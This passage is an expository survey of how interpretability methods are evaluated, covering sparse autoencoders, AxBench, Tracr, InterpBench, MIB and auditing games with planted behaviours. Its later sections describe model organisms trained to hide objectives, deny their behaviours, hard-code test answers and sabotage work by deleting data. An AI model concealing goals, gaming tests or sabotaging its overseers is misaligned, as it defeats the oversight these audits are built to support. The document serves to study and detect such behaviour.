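If an SAE finds the features that a model uses, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder and once using the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

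Two SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features in a model with 160 million parameters, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs were larger. Among nine SAEs trained on the smaller model with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Older designs trained with the $\lambda$ penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs. Some of the unshared features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865, but the feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

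Reconstruction scores are a poor guide to whether an SAE's features have settled. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features closely matched between the smaller-data SAE and the 500-million-token SAE rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the 500-million-token result with 5 million tokens.

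Ghosh and colleagues also describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues that makes the instability less alarming. Features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction, and they fall into groups that together cover the same space each time. The SAEs may be dividing the same space in different ways. This is reassuring for someone studying the whole space, but an auditor who cites one feature depends on a particular division. A feature that contributes little to reconstruction can also still be important, as the district in the bank's letters shows.

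### AxBench: comparison with simple methods

SAE features could still be useful if they worked better than the alternatives. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE features, which should have favoured the SAEs.

The detection task tested whether each method could recognise a concept in a text, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The steering task tested whether each method could make the model include the concept in its answers. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 on how well they included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

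| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means takes the average activity on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. This simple calculation, using 144 examples per concept, beat the SAE at both tasks.

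The last two rows suggest that bad labels caused much of the failure at detection. Using labelled examples to choose the feature raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable feature often existed under some other label. Even then, detection was barely better than counting words, and steering did not improve.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up on the labelling problem. They matched SAE features to the tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per site. For several sites, steering with these features came close to AxBench's LoRA result but fell short of prompting. The comparison favours SAEs because Jørgensen and Hansen tested features that their own procedure had picked, while the methods in AxBench had to handle the concepts they were given. Prompting also did better with the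 new labels, which suggests that these concepts were easier. The result shows that some SAE features steer well, but it doesn't show that an SAE will have a feature for the concept an auditor cares about.

### When a feature is silent

An auditor may want to show that a model did not use certain information. Suppose the bank's language model has an SAE feature for "medical condition", and the auditor finds that it did not activate on any declined application. The auditor might naturally conclude that health played no part in those decisions.

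Feature absorption makes this conclusion unsafe. Suppose the model represents a mention of diabetes as one unit of "medical condition" plus one unit of "diabetes", in perpendicular directions. An SAE with a separate feature for each reconstructs this with strengths of 1 and 1, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs it equally well with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, at a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours a "diabetes" feature that also carries the "medical condition" signal. The "medical condition" feature then stays at zero whenever the condition is diabetes, even though the model still represents diabetes as a medical condition.

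Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" feature that responds to 95% of words beginning with S and fails on an arbitrary 5%. An auditor who checked 20 random words beginning with S would have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no failures. Absorption got worse as SAEs grew larger, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data did not reliably reduce it. The SAEBench metric measures absorption using the first letters of words, where the right answer is obvious, so it does not measure how often features for medical conditions fail.

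If the auditor can name a concept, a probe trained on labelled examples is a better check for it than an inactive feature, because probes detected concepts well in AxBench. If the probe detects health information in the model's activity, the auditor can remove the mention of diabetes from the letter and see whether the decision changes.

### Finding concepts nobody thought to test

Probes and difference in means both require someone to name the concept first and collect examples of it. An auditor who never thought of the district would not train a probe for it, but an SAE might still produce a feature for it. *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026) makes this defence of SAEs in its title. Wu and colleagues likewise regard SAEs and supervised methods as complementary.

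Many of the weaknesses above matter less for discovery. If a feature's description is wrong, the auditor finds out by changing the district in a few letters and seeing no effect, and loses only some time. Differences between seeds can even help, since a second SAE may contain features that the first missed. But SAEs are biased towards common features and may well miss a rare one like the district, so finding nothing is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

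The evidence that SAEs help discover unknown concepts also rests on fewer measurements than the evidence against using them on known ones. Apart from loss recovered and the description score, every SAEBench metric starts from concepts that people had already chosen. So does AxBench, and the benchmark MIB compares SAE features with ordinary neurons on known variables. Exercises in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team has to find it are a more direct test of discovery.

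## Benchmarks built from models with known circuits

Deletion, ablation and reconstruction scores test an explanation without comparing it to a known correct one. Researchers can make that comparison if they build the network themselves and decide in advance which components do what. They can then run an interpretability method on the network and compare the circuit it returns with the one they built. Knowing the rules of the task isn't enough. Sheng and Fu knew every rule behind their proof tasks, but they had no correct circuit to check against because the models they trained could have followed those rules in many different ways.

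### A program compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations roughly match the parts of a transformer. Operations on single tokens become MLP layers, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads. The compiler constructs the weights directly, without training.

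One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It first marks every token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if not. It then averages these marks over all positions up to the current one. For the text "x a c x" the steps are:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark: is this token an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction of x so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

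The compiled network has four layers: attention, MLP, attention, MLP. The first and last do nothing and exist only because the architecture requires them. The first MLP writes the marks, and the second attention layer does the averaging. The layers pass information through 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction, so anyone with the labels can read the mechanism from the network's activity.

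This circuit has four connections. The input feeds the first MLP, which uses the letters, and the second attention layer, which uses the positions. The MLP passes its marks to that attention layer, which passes the fractions to the output.

### Precision and recall

An input, four layers and an output allow 15 forward connections, of which 4 belong to the circuit. Suppose a discovery method returns five connections. Three are correct. The other two are a direct link from input to output and a link from the idle first attention layer to the second. Then

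$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct connections returned}}{\text{all connections returned}} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.60, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct connections returned}}{\text{all connections in the circuit}} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75.$$

The connection it missed carries positions from the input to the second attention layer. Miller and colleagues showed that resampling makes such a connection look unnecessary. The program can't average over earlier positions without knowing the positions, so the connection belongs in the reference circuit. But a researcher who only wanted to explain why outputs differ between texts could reasonably leave it out. Even when the program is known, somebody has to decide what counts as part of the circuit before recall is meaningful.

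Most discovery methods score every connection and let the user choose the cut-off, which affects precision and recall. A common summary across cut-offs is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Making the network look ordinary

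Compiled networks are unusual in that most of their weights are zero and each number inside them has a single meaning. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to recover the original program from Tracr weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs did the same job as the originals. The method needs a large set of networks paired with their programs, which a compiler can supply but ordinary training can't. An interpretability tool might likewise do well on compiled networks by exploiting patterns specific to the compiler.

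Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing them. They cut the x-counting network from 14 numbers per position to 6 without hurting its performance. With a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network still got almost every answer right, but its activity no longer matched the original's (the average similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). It apparently used a different encoding for where each number should go, so the original network's known circuit could no longer serve as its answer key.

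Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench* by training each network to follow a circuit they had chosen. The collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one based on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

For example, to train a new network to work like the x-counting program, the researchers assign the job of marking x's to one of the network's components. They run the network on "x a c x", but replace that component's activity with its activity on "a x x c". The same swap in the compiled program gives the fractions 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, so training rewards the new network for giving those too. This technique already existed, but it ignored components with no assigned job, which Gupta and colleagues found often ended up influencing the output. Their stricter version also swaps the activity of these components and penalises any change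 in the output. They trained the 16 main networks until all of them passed both kinds of swap on every validation input.

The resulting weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinary network. Gupta and colleagues also ran the discovery method ACDC on compiled, InterpBench and ordinarily trained networks for 11 tasks, then ablated whatever ACDC rejected. The InterpBench networks' accuracy tracked that of the ordinary networks more closely than the compiled networks' accuracy did.

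InterpBench's circuits are less certain than Tracr's, which are compiled and therefore correct by construction. An InterpBench circuit is correct in the sense that the network passes the swap tests. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components' activity with averages, only components in the circuit mattered, but when they replaced it with zeros (zero ablation), some components outside the circuit mattered as well. A component outside the circuit can still add a constant to the output, which no swap would reveal. They concede that the circuits may be "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

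They used the 16 networks to compare five circuit discovery methods. ACDC, which tests connections by replacing their activity, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. A randomly chosen ACDC result was better than a randomly chosen probing result about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which used a handful of tasks with mostly hand-found circuits, had not found a clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection's activity, did badly. EAP-IG improves that estimate by averaging gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's.

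### MIB: common tests for ordinary models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, mostly uses ordinary language models whose circuits nobody knows for certain. It makes methods comparable by fixing almost everything else, including the data and the altered prompts that supply replacement activity. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark and the results of a public competition on it.

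The benchmark's four models are GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and answering school science questions from the ARC dataset. The benchmark includes a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right.

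In the circuit track, each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. For each size $k$, MIB calculates the normalised faithfulness $f(k)$, which is 1 when the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the model does. It then computes two scores, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit–model distance (CMD):

$$\text{CPR} = \int f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

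A high CPR and a low CMD are good. Suppose there were only three circuit sizes, weighted equally. A method whose circuits score 0.6, 1.0 and 1.7 has a CPR of 1.10 and a CMD of 0.37. A method whose circuits score 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 has a CPR of 0.97 and a CMD of 0.03. The first method has the higher CPR because one of its circuits outperforms the model, perhaps by leaving out components that push towards the wrong answer. Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding the parts that help a model do a task and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including undesirable behaviour, so an auditor would normally want CMD.

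Three teams entered eight circuit methods in the competition. One team's best method averaged the scores of four existing ones. Another team recalculated the scores on resampled data and dropped connections whose effect kept switching between helpful and harmful. The third scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections. The table gives results published in November 2025 for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. It also gives the methods' scores on an InterpBench model whose circuit is known. Higher InterpBench scores are better.

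| Method | InterpBench model | CMD, GPT-2 | CPR, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | – |
| EAP, replacing with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| EAP, replacing with optimised values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| EAP, replacing from altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| EAP-IG on activity | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.82 |
| Average of four methods | – | 0.03 | 2.43 |
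| Dropping unstable connections | – | 0.02 | 1.89 |
| Scoring whole paths | – | 0.02 | 2.24 |

Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on which score was used. On this task, CMD hardly distinguishes the good methods, six of which scored 0.02 or 0.03. A CMD near zero also doesn't establish that a method found the mechanism, since Chen and colleagues found two circuits in GPT-2 that solve this task and barely overlap. Methods have more room to improve on the harder ARC questions, where the lowest CMD for Llama was 0.18, compared with 0.74 for a random circuit. Teams submitted no results for many combinations of model and task, and the competition did not compare running times.

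MIB keeps one set of test prompts private, and developers must upload their results to get a score on it. This partly follows the metrologists' rule that the same material shouldn't be used for both calibration and checking. But the private prompts come from the same tasks and run on the same public models, so a developer can still tune a method to those models. InterpBench publishes its answer keys along with its networks.

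### Finding a variable

MIB's other track tests methods for finding where a model stores one of an algorithm's variables, and scores the answers by interchange intervention accuracy. For example, a person adding 27 + 15 would carry a 1, because the units add up to 12. An entrant submits a way to translate the model's activity into features, and says which features encode the carry. If the entrant is right, copying those features from a run on 27 + 15 into a run on 21 + 13 should make the model answer 44 instead of 34.

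The strongest baseline was usually distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activity from examples of such swaps. In Llama, DAS averaged 94% across layers for the answer to multiple-choice questions but 54% for the carry. In Gemma, it averaged 31% for the carry. MIB also compared sparse autoencoder features with raw neurons, using the same procedure to select from each. The autoencoder features had the lower layer average in all twelve comparisons that Arad and colleagues report, which is consistent with their poor results in AxBench.

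One team entered two non-linear variants of DAS. Both raised Llama's score from 58% to 70% for the variable representing a city's country. Arad and colleagues repeat Sutter and colleagues' warning that a flexible translation can find a variable the model doesn't contain, and ask for more controls. The simpler variant did about as well as the more flexible one, which slightly eases this concern.

The city questions come from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that SAEBench also uses to test whether a method can isolate one attribute of a thing from the others. Changing the intended attribute, such as a city's continent, counts towards the Cause score. Leaving the other attributes alone counts towards the Iso (isolation) score, and the overall score is the average of the two. On Llama2-7B, with cities and other entities that the method had not seen in training, a version of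 DAS trained on both goals scored 60.1%, and a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6%. Copying all the activity scored 40.5%, so the scale has a high floor. The highest achievable score is unknown, because *RAVEL* records which country a city is in but not how Llama stores that fact. None of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language, which may reflect how the model stores them instead of a failure of the methods.

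### Does success carry over?

The main objection to artificial circuits is that a method's success on them may be weak evidence that it works on a large model. InterpBench's indirect-object network has 24 attention heads and performs one task, while GPT-2 small, itself tiny by current standards, has 144 and uses the same components for many tasks. Gupta and colleagues accept that results on their networks may not represent larger models. Lindner and colleagues ask readers to treat a test on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

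The competition results give some support to the objection. The two versions of EAP that came second and third on the InterpBench model had by far the worst CMD on GPT-2 apart from random circuits, while the version of EAP-IG that came last on the InterpBench model was among the best on GPT-2. Someone who picked a method by its score against the known circuit could easily have picked badly. Part of the disagreement may arise because those two versions of EAP choose connections using one kind of replacement and MIB tests them with another. The two columns also measure different things. CMD compares only behaviour, and Geng and colleagues found that behavioural scores can favour the wrong circuit even on InterpBench networks. The disagreement therefore doesn't establish which column is misleading.

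Results may not carry over between two ordinary models either. On the indirect-object task, the method that scores whole paths had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, where a random circuit gets 0.72.

Gupta and colleagues reply that a method that can't recover a circuit from a small network with a single job won't give faithful results on a state-of-the-art language model. This argument is strong when the cause of the failure is also present in large models. For example, a method that overlooks backup components in a small network will probably overlook them in a large one too. The argument is weaker when the failure comes from how the researchers made the network. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection, and suggest that this is why plain EAP did badly. Ordinary models may not have this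 problem. In MIB, EAP with altered prompts equalled EAP-IG's CMD on GPT-2, though it was worse on Qwen-2.5 (0.15 against 0.02). Lindner and colleagues also point out that some methods may rely on properties of real models that compiled ones lack. Evaluators should therefore find out why a method failed on an artificial network before rejecting it.

With that check, known circuits are useful for rejecting methods and for comparing them on networks of the same kind. ACDC outperformed subnetwork probing on small networks that run short algorithms. An auditor would most like to know how often the method is wrong about the bank's model. A benchmark can't provide that error rate, because the bank's model isn't a random draw from the networks in the benchmark.

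A method's precision would differ between a small network and a large one even if the method worked equally well on both. Suppose a method finds 90% of the connections in a circuit and wrongly includes 5% of the rest. In a small network with 100 connections, 20 of them in the circuit, it returns 18 correct connections and 4 wrong ones, so its precision is 82%. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections. If 1,000 of them belong to the circuit, the same method returns 900 correct connections and 1,550 wrong ones, so its precision is 37%.

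## Benchmarks built from models with planted behaviours

Researchers can also create a known answer by planting a behaviour instead of a circuit. They fine-tune an ordinary language model (train it a little further) until, for example, it favours one country in policy discussions or suggests lower doses for patients of one race. They then ask someone who doesn't know what they planted to find it. The fine-tuned model, called a model organism, can be much larger than a network with a known circuit, because nobody has to know how it produces the behaviour.

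The answer key for a model with a planted behaviour is a sentence, such as "the model declines applicants from one district", rather than the list of components used for a compiled network. The score therefore shows whether a tool helped someone identify the planted behaviour, not whether the tool's explanation was faithful. Suppose a tool prints words related to a lending model's activity, and one of them is the district's name. An auditor who then changes the postcode on a few forms will discover the bias, even if the tool is wrong about how the model uses the district. A perfectly faithful list of 2,000 connections might give the same auditor no idea what to test.

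### A hidden objective and four blind teams

Marks and colleagues introduced this kind of auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek the approval of its reward model, the program that grades a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Their tools included SAEs. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues credit the teams' successes to inspecting active features.

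People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also vary in skill, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes replacing human players with language-model agents, which can play the same game many times from the same starting point. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. The agents tended to get stuck on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

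Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. In one example, an agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed the guess. A bank's outside auditor may not have the training data, and would then have only the interpretability tools.

### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one model with one objective can't show whether the tool works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else.

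Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of then training the model not to admit it. They planted the behaviour with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having it. To stop the model admitting the behaviour, one method trained it to imitate answers with the admissions removed, and the other, KTO, also penalised the original admissions. In a March 2026 summary, they reported that document-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts before being trained not to admit it and about 2% after KTO.

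The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

The most helpful tools changed how the agent prompted the model. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, with no chat format. User sampling has the model write the user's next message, and prefilling forces its answer to begin with chosen words. In the "batch" versions, a second language model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results at once.

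| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, batch | 58.0% |
| User sampling, batch | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, batch | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Five of the tools work on the model's internals, including honesty steering, which adds a direction to the model's activity intended to make its answers more honest. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models without KTO, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with KTO. SAEs and the logit lens, which shows the words that a model's intermediate activity favours, gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activity in words, did better but fell short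 of the best prompting tools.

SAEs did help with some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two batch tools. The SAE result may also overstate how useful SAEs are, because Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one.

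### Evidence that the auditor doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They told a language model what the planted behaviour was and asked whether a tool's output pointed towards it. Several tools that produced good evidence on this test did not help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent often didn't use the tool it was offered, and it never tried basic text completion in two-thirds of the runs where that was available. Other tools distracted the agent. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. With Petri's summaries, the agent did only about a third as much probing of its own. It identified the models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but those with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

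The agent also missed clues in the evidence it had. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers to the tests. The model's SAE features included one for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding. An auditor has to find the right hypothesis among a huge number of possibilities, so it can miss a clue that a judge who already knows the answer would easily recognise.

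AuditBench therefore scores a tool and an auditor together. A low score may mean the tool is uninformative or the agent used it badly, and a more capable agent might do much better with the same SAE features. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. Anthropic's researchers warn that their agents also fail in ways people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human auditor.

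### When the model explains itself

An auditor may gain nothing from looking inside a model that gives the right explanation when asked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with 720 small models that are given ten named fields and make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. Each model follows a planted rule that uses one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to state their true rule as the reason for a decision, a third learned to state a false rule based on other fields, and the rest learned no explanation.

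An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest. In some versions it also saw the model's own explanations or one interpretability tool's output for the same ten cases. Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much a tool can help. Let $D$ be the ten decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $\mathrm{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the listed information, then

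$$\mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}.$$

The quantity $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond everything else the auditor has. If the model's responses already contain its true rule in full, $I$ is zero, and even a perfectly faithful tool cannot improve the best possible score.

These are the average accuracies for the three groups of models:

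| Besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching, related to gradients | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

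Only the gradient-based tools reliably helped, and their advantage was modest. Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that took a vote among all the decision trees consistent with the ten decisions. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% without looking inside the model. The program had an advantage because the form of the rules was built into it, but its scores suggest that an auditor could get much of the same benefit by reasoning better about the ten decisions.

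For the rules with four fields, every method scored about 57–61%, not much better than always guessing the more common answer. Each of these rules has 16 possible paths, so ten decisions leave at least six unseen.

Because Zhong and colleagues knew which fields each rule used, they could also check the tools' output directly, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. In one set of models, gradient scores distinguished the fields in the rule from other fields with an area under the ROC curve above 0.79, while SAE scores were at chance, about 0.50.

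In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) audited 163 models, each of which had learned to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, to treat young patients more aggressively or to give Asian patients lower doses. Without interpretability tools, the auditing agent did best on models whose written reasoning often mentioned the bias (a rank correlation of 0.79). The effect of adding these tools depended on the bias. All three helped the agent find the race bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding the age bias.

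### Too easy or too hard to find

The most serious objection to these benchmarks is that planted behaviours may not resemble natural ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that planting a behaviour can leave obvious traces throughout a model. They ran 33 models with planted behaviours, and the original versions of those models, on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activity over the first few tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking, this difference translated into words like "culinary".

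An agent with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges. An agent that could only chat did so for 39%, with up to 50 exchanges. Ordinary chat training left few or no such traces. A tool could therefore do well on planted behaviours by detecting narrow fine-tuning, but fail on a bias that a lending model absorbed gradually from past decisions.

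Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training data. In their tests, even one unrelated text for every ten on the planted subject greatly weakened the traces, though one model also learned the planted facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues found this method less reliable. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

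The training method strongly affected the results even though the quirks were equally strong, and the ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Szablewski and colleagues also trained new models on the original models' answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in the new models, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained ones. The same interpretability tool can therefore look good or bad depending on how the test models were trained. AuditBench shows this problem at a larger scale. For the same 14 behaviours, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on document-trained models without KTO and 22.2% on conversation-trained models with it.

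Zhong and colleagues defend simple planted rules as a lower bound on the difficulty of real audits. If a method fails when the rule is short and the fields have names, it is unlikely to succeed on a real model. But the failure may come from how the researchers made the model, as it may with Gupta and colleagues' small networks.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this in *Pando*. They retrained 80 of its models to follow the same rules, using pairs of better and worse answers instead of examples to imitate. Retraining restored much of the chat ability the original models had lost. The logit lens improved most on the models whose chat quality and general knowledge recovered most. This was only a correlation, and it appeared clearly for only one of the nine tools, but it suggests that some of *Pando*'s models were harder to interpret than undamaged models would be.

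Wang and colleagues propose checking that a model organism still has its original knowledge, chats normally, and reasons and represents text much as it did before. None of the 11 earlier projects they reviewed had fully reported chat quality. But these checks can't yet show whether a benchmark is too easy or too hard. Among the medical models, those with better medical accuracy revealed more about the race bias, while those with better chat quality revealed less about the gender bias. Wang and colleagues also warn that developers could over-optimise for the checks.

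Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which will most resemble a future model. Szablewski and colleagues give similar advice, and also ask designers to match models on how strongly they show their planted behaviours and to report that strength. These steps would make it harder for a tool to succeed just because one training method happened to suit it, but all the methods might still differ from natural training in the same way.

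### Tuning a tool to the test

Sheshadri and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues have published their models, so developers can tune tools on them or train an auditor to recognise the planted behaviours. Even careful designers have trouble separating development from testing. Anthropic used the hidden-objective game for both, and acknowledges that its success rates in the game may be unrepresentative. Sheshadri and colleagues restricted tool development to 12 of their 56 models, but included those 12 in their published results.

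Zhong and colleagues tested how much deliberate tuning would achieve. They had a coding agent spend about 25 hours trying 78 versions of an auditing agent, using only the car-buying models that had learned no explanations. The best version scored 82.7% on car buying and 80.6% on other subjects, compared with 80.7% and 79.2% for relevance patching. Most of the small gain carried over to the other subjects, so there was little sign of overfitting. But those subjects also used ten-field forms and short decision trees, so the test could not show whether the gain would extend to a different kind of model. Designers can update such a benchmark by planting new rules, but a developer could still tune a tool to rules of that kind.

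### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. Its scoring is also lenient, because an agent that makes nine false reports and one correct one gets full marks. At a bank, each false report could lead to an expensive investigation or the withdrawal of a sound model.

Szablewski and colleagues checked for one kind of false alarm by scoring their tools' output against quirks that the model did not have. Activation oracles rarely produced a false match, but many logit lens results were no better than the background level of false matches. Anthropic tested an agent that writes a test for a given behaviour. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The agent was given the behaviour to look for, which makes the task much easier than an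 open-ended audit.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a blind auditing game that included benign models. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. A human auditor had two hours to study the results of automated tests, about 2,100 conversations per model, and classified all five models correctly. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

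On its own, the automated system exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but these did not stand out in its overall summaries and averages because even the benign models often misbehaved in other ways. The auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, which made the game easy. Two clean models are also too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The audit relied on the models' behaviour rather than their internals, so it can't show how often an interpretability tool would lead an auditor to accuse a clean model.

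## NIST: principles for explanations, but no test method

Researchers have proposed many ways to score an explanation but have not agreed on any. An industry that needs an agreed measurement can turn to its national measurement institute, which in the United States is NIST. NIST is responsible by statute for advancing research on how to measure and test AI.

NIST can publish guidelines and test methods, compare products and help write standards, but it doesn't certify AI systems. Its overview *Artificial intelligence* describes its mission as "nonregulatory". Companies may ignore its guidelines, and the standards it supports are voluntary, as it explains in a newer overview, *Super intelligence*. The new title follows a September 2026 executive order directing NIST to use this term, and several of its pages now use "SI" instead of "AI".

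According to *SI measurement and evaluation*, NIST has run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of AI systems, starting with fingerprint matching in the late 1960s. These evaluations have mostly measured accuracy and robustness, and NIST lists interpretability among the measurements still "under investigation". NIST runs standardised tests of face recognition on data that developers cannot obtain. It can count errors because it knows who is in each photograph, but nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for checking an explanation of a lending model.

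### The four principles

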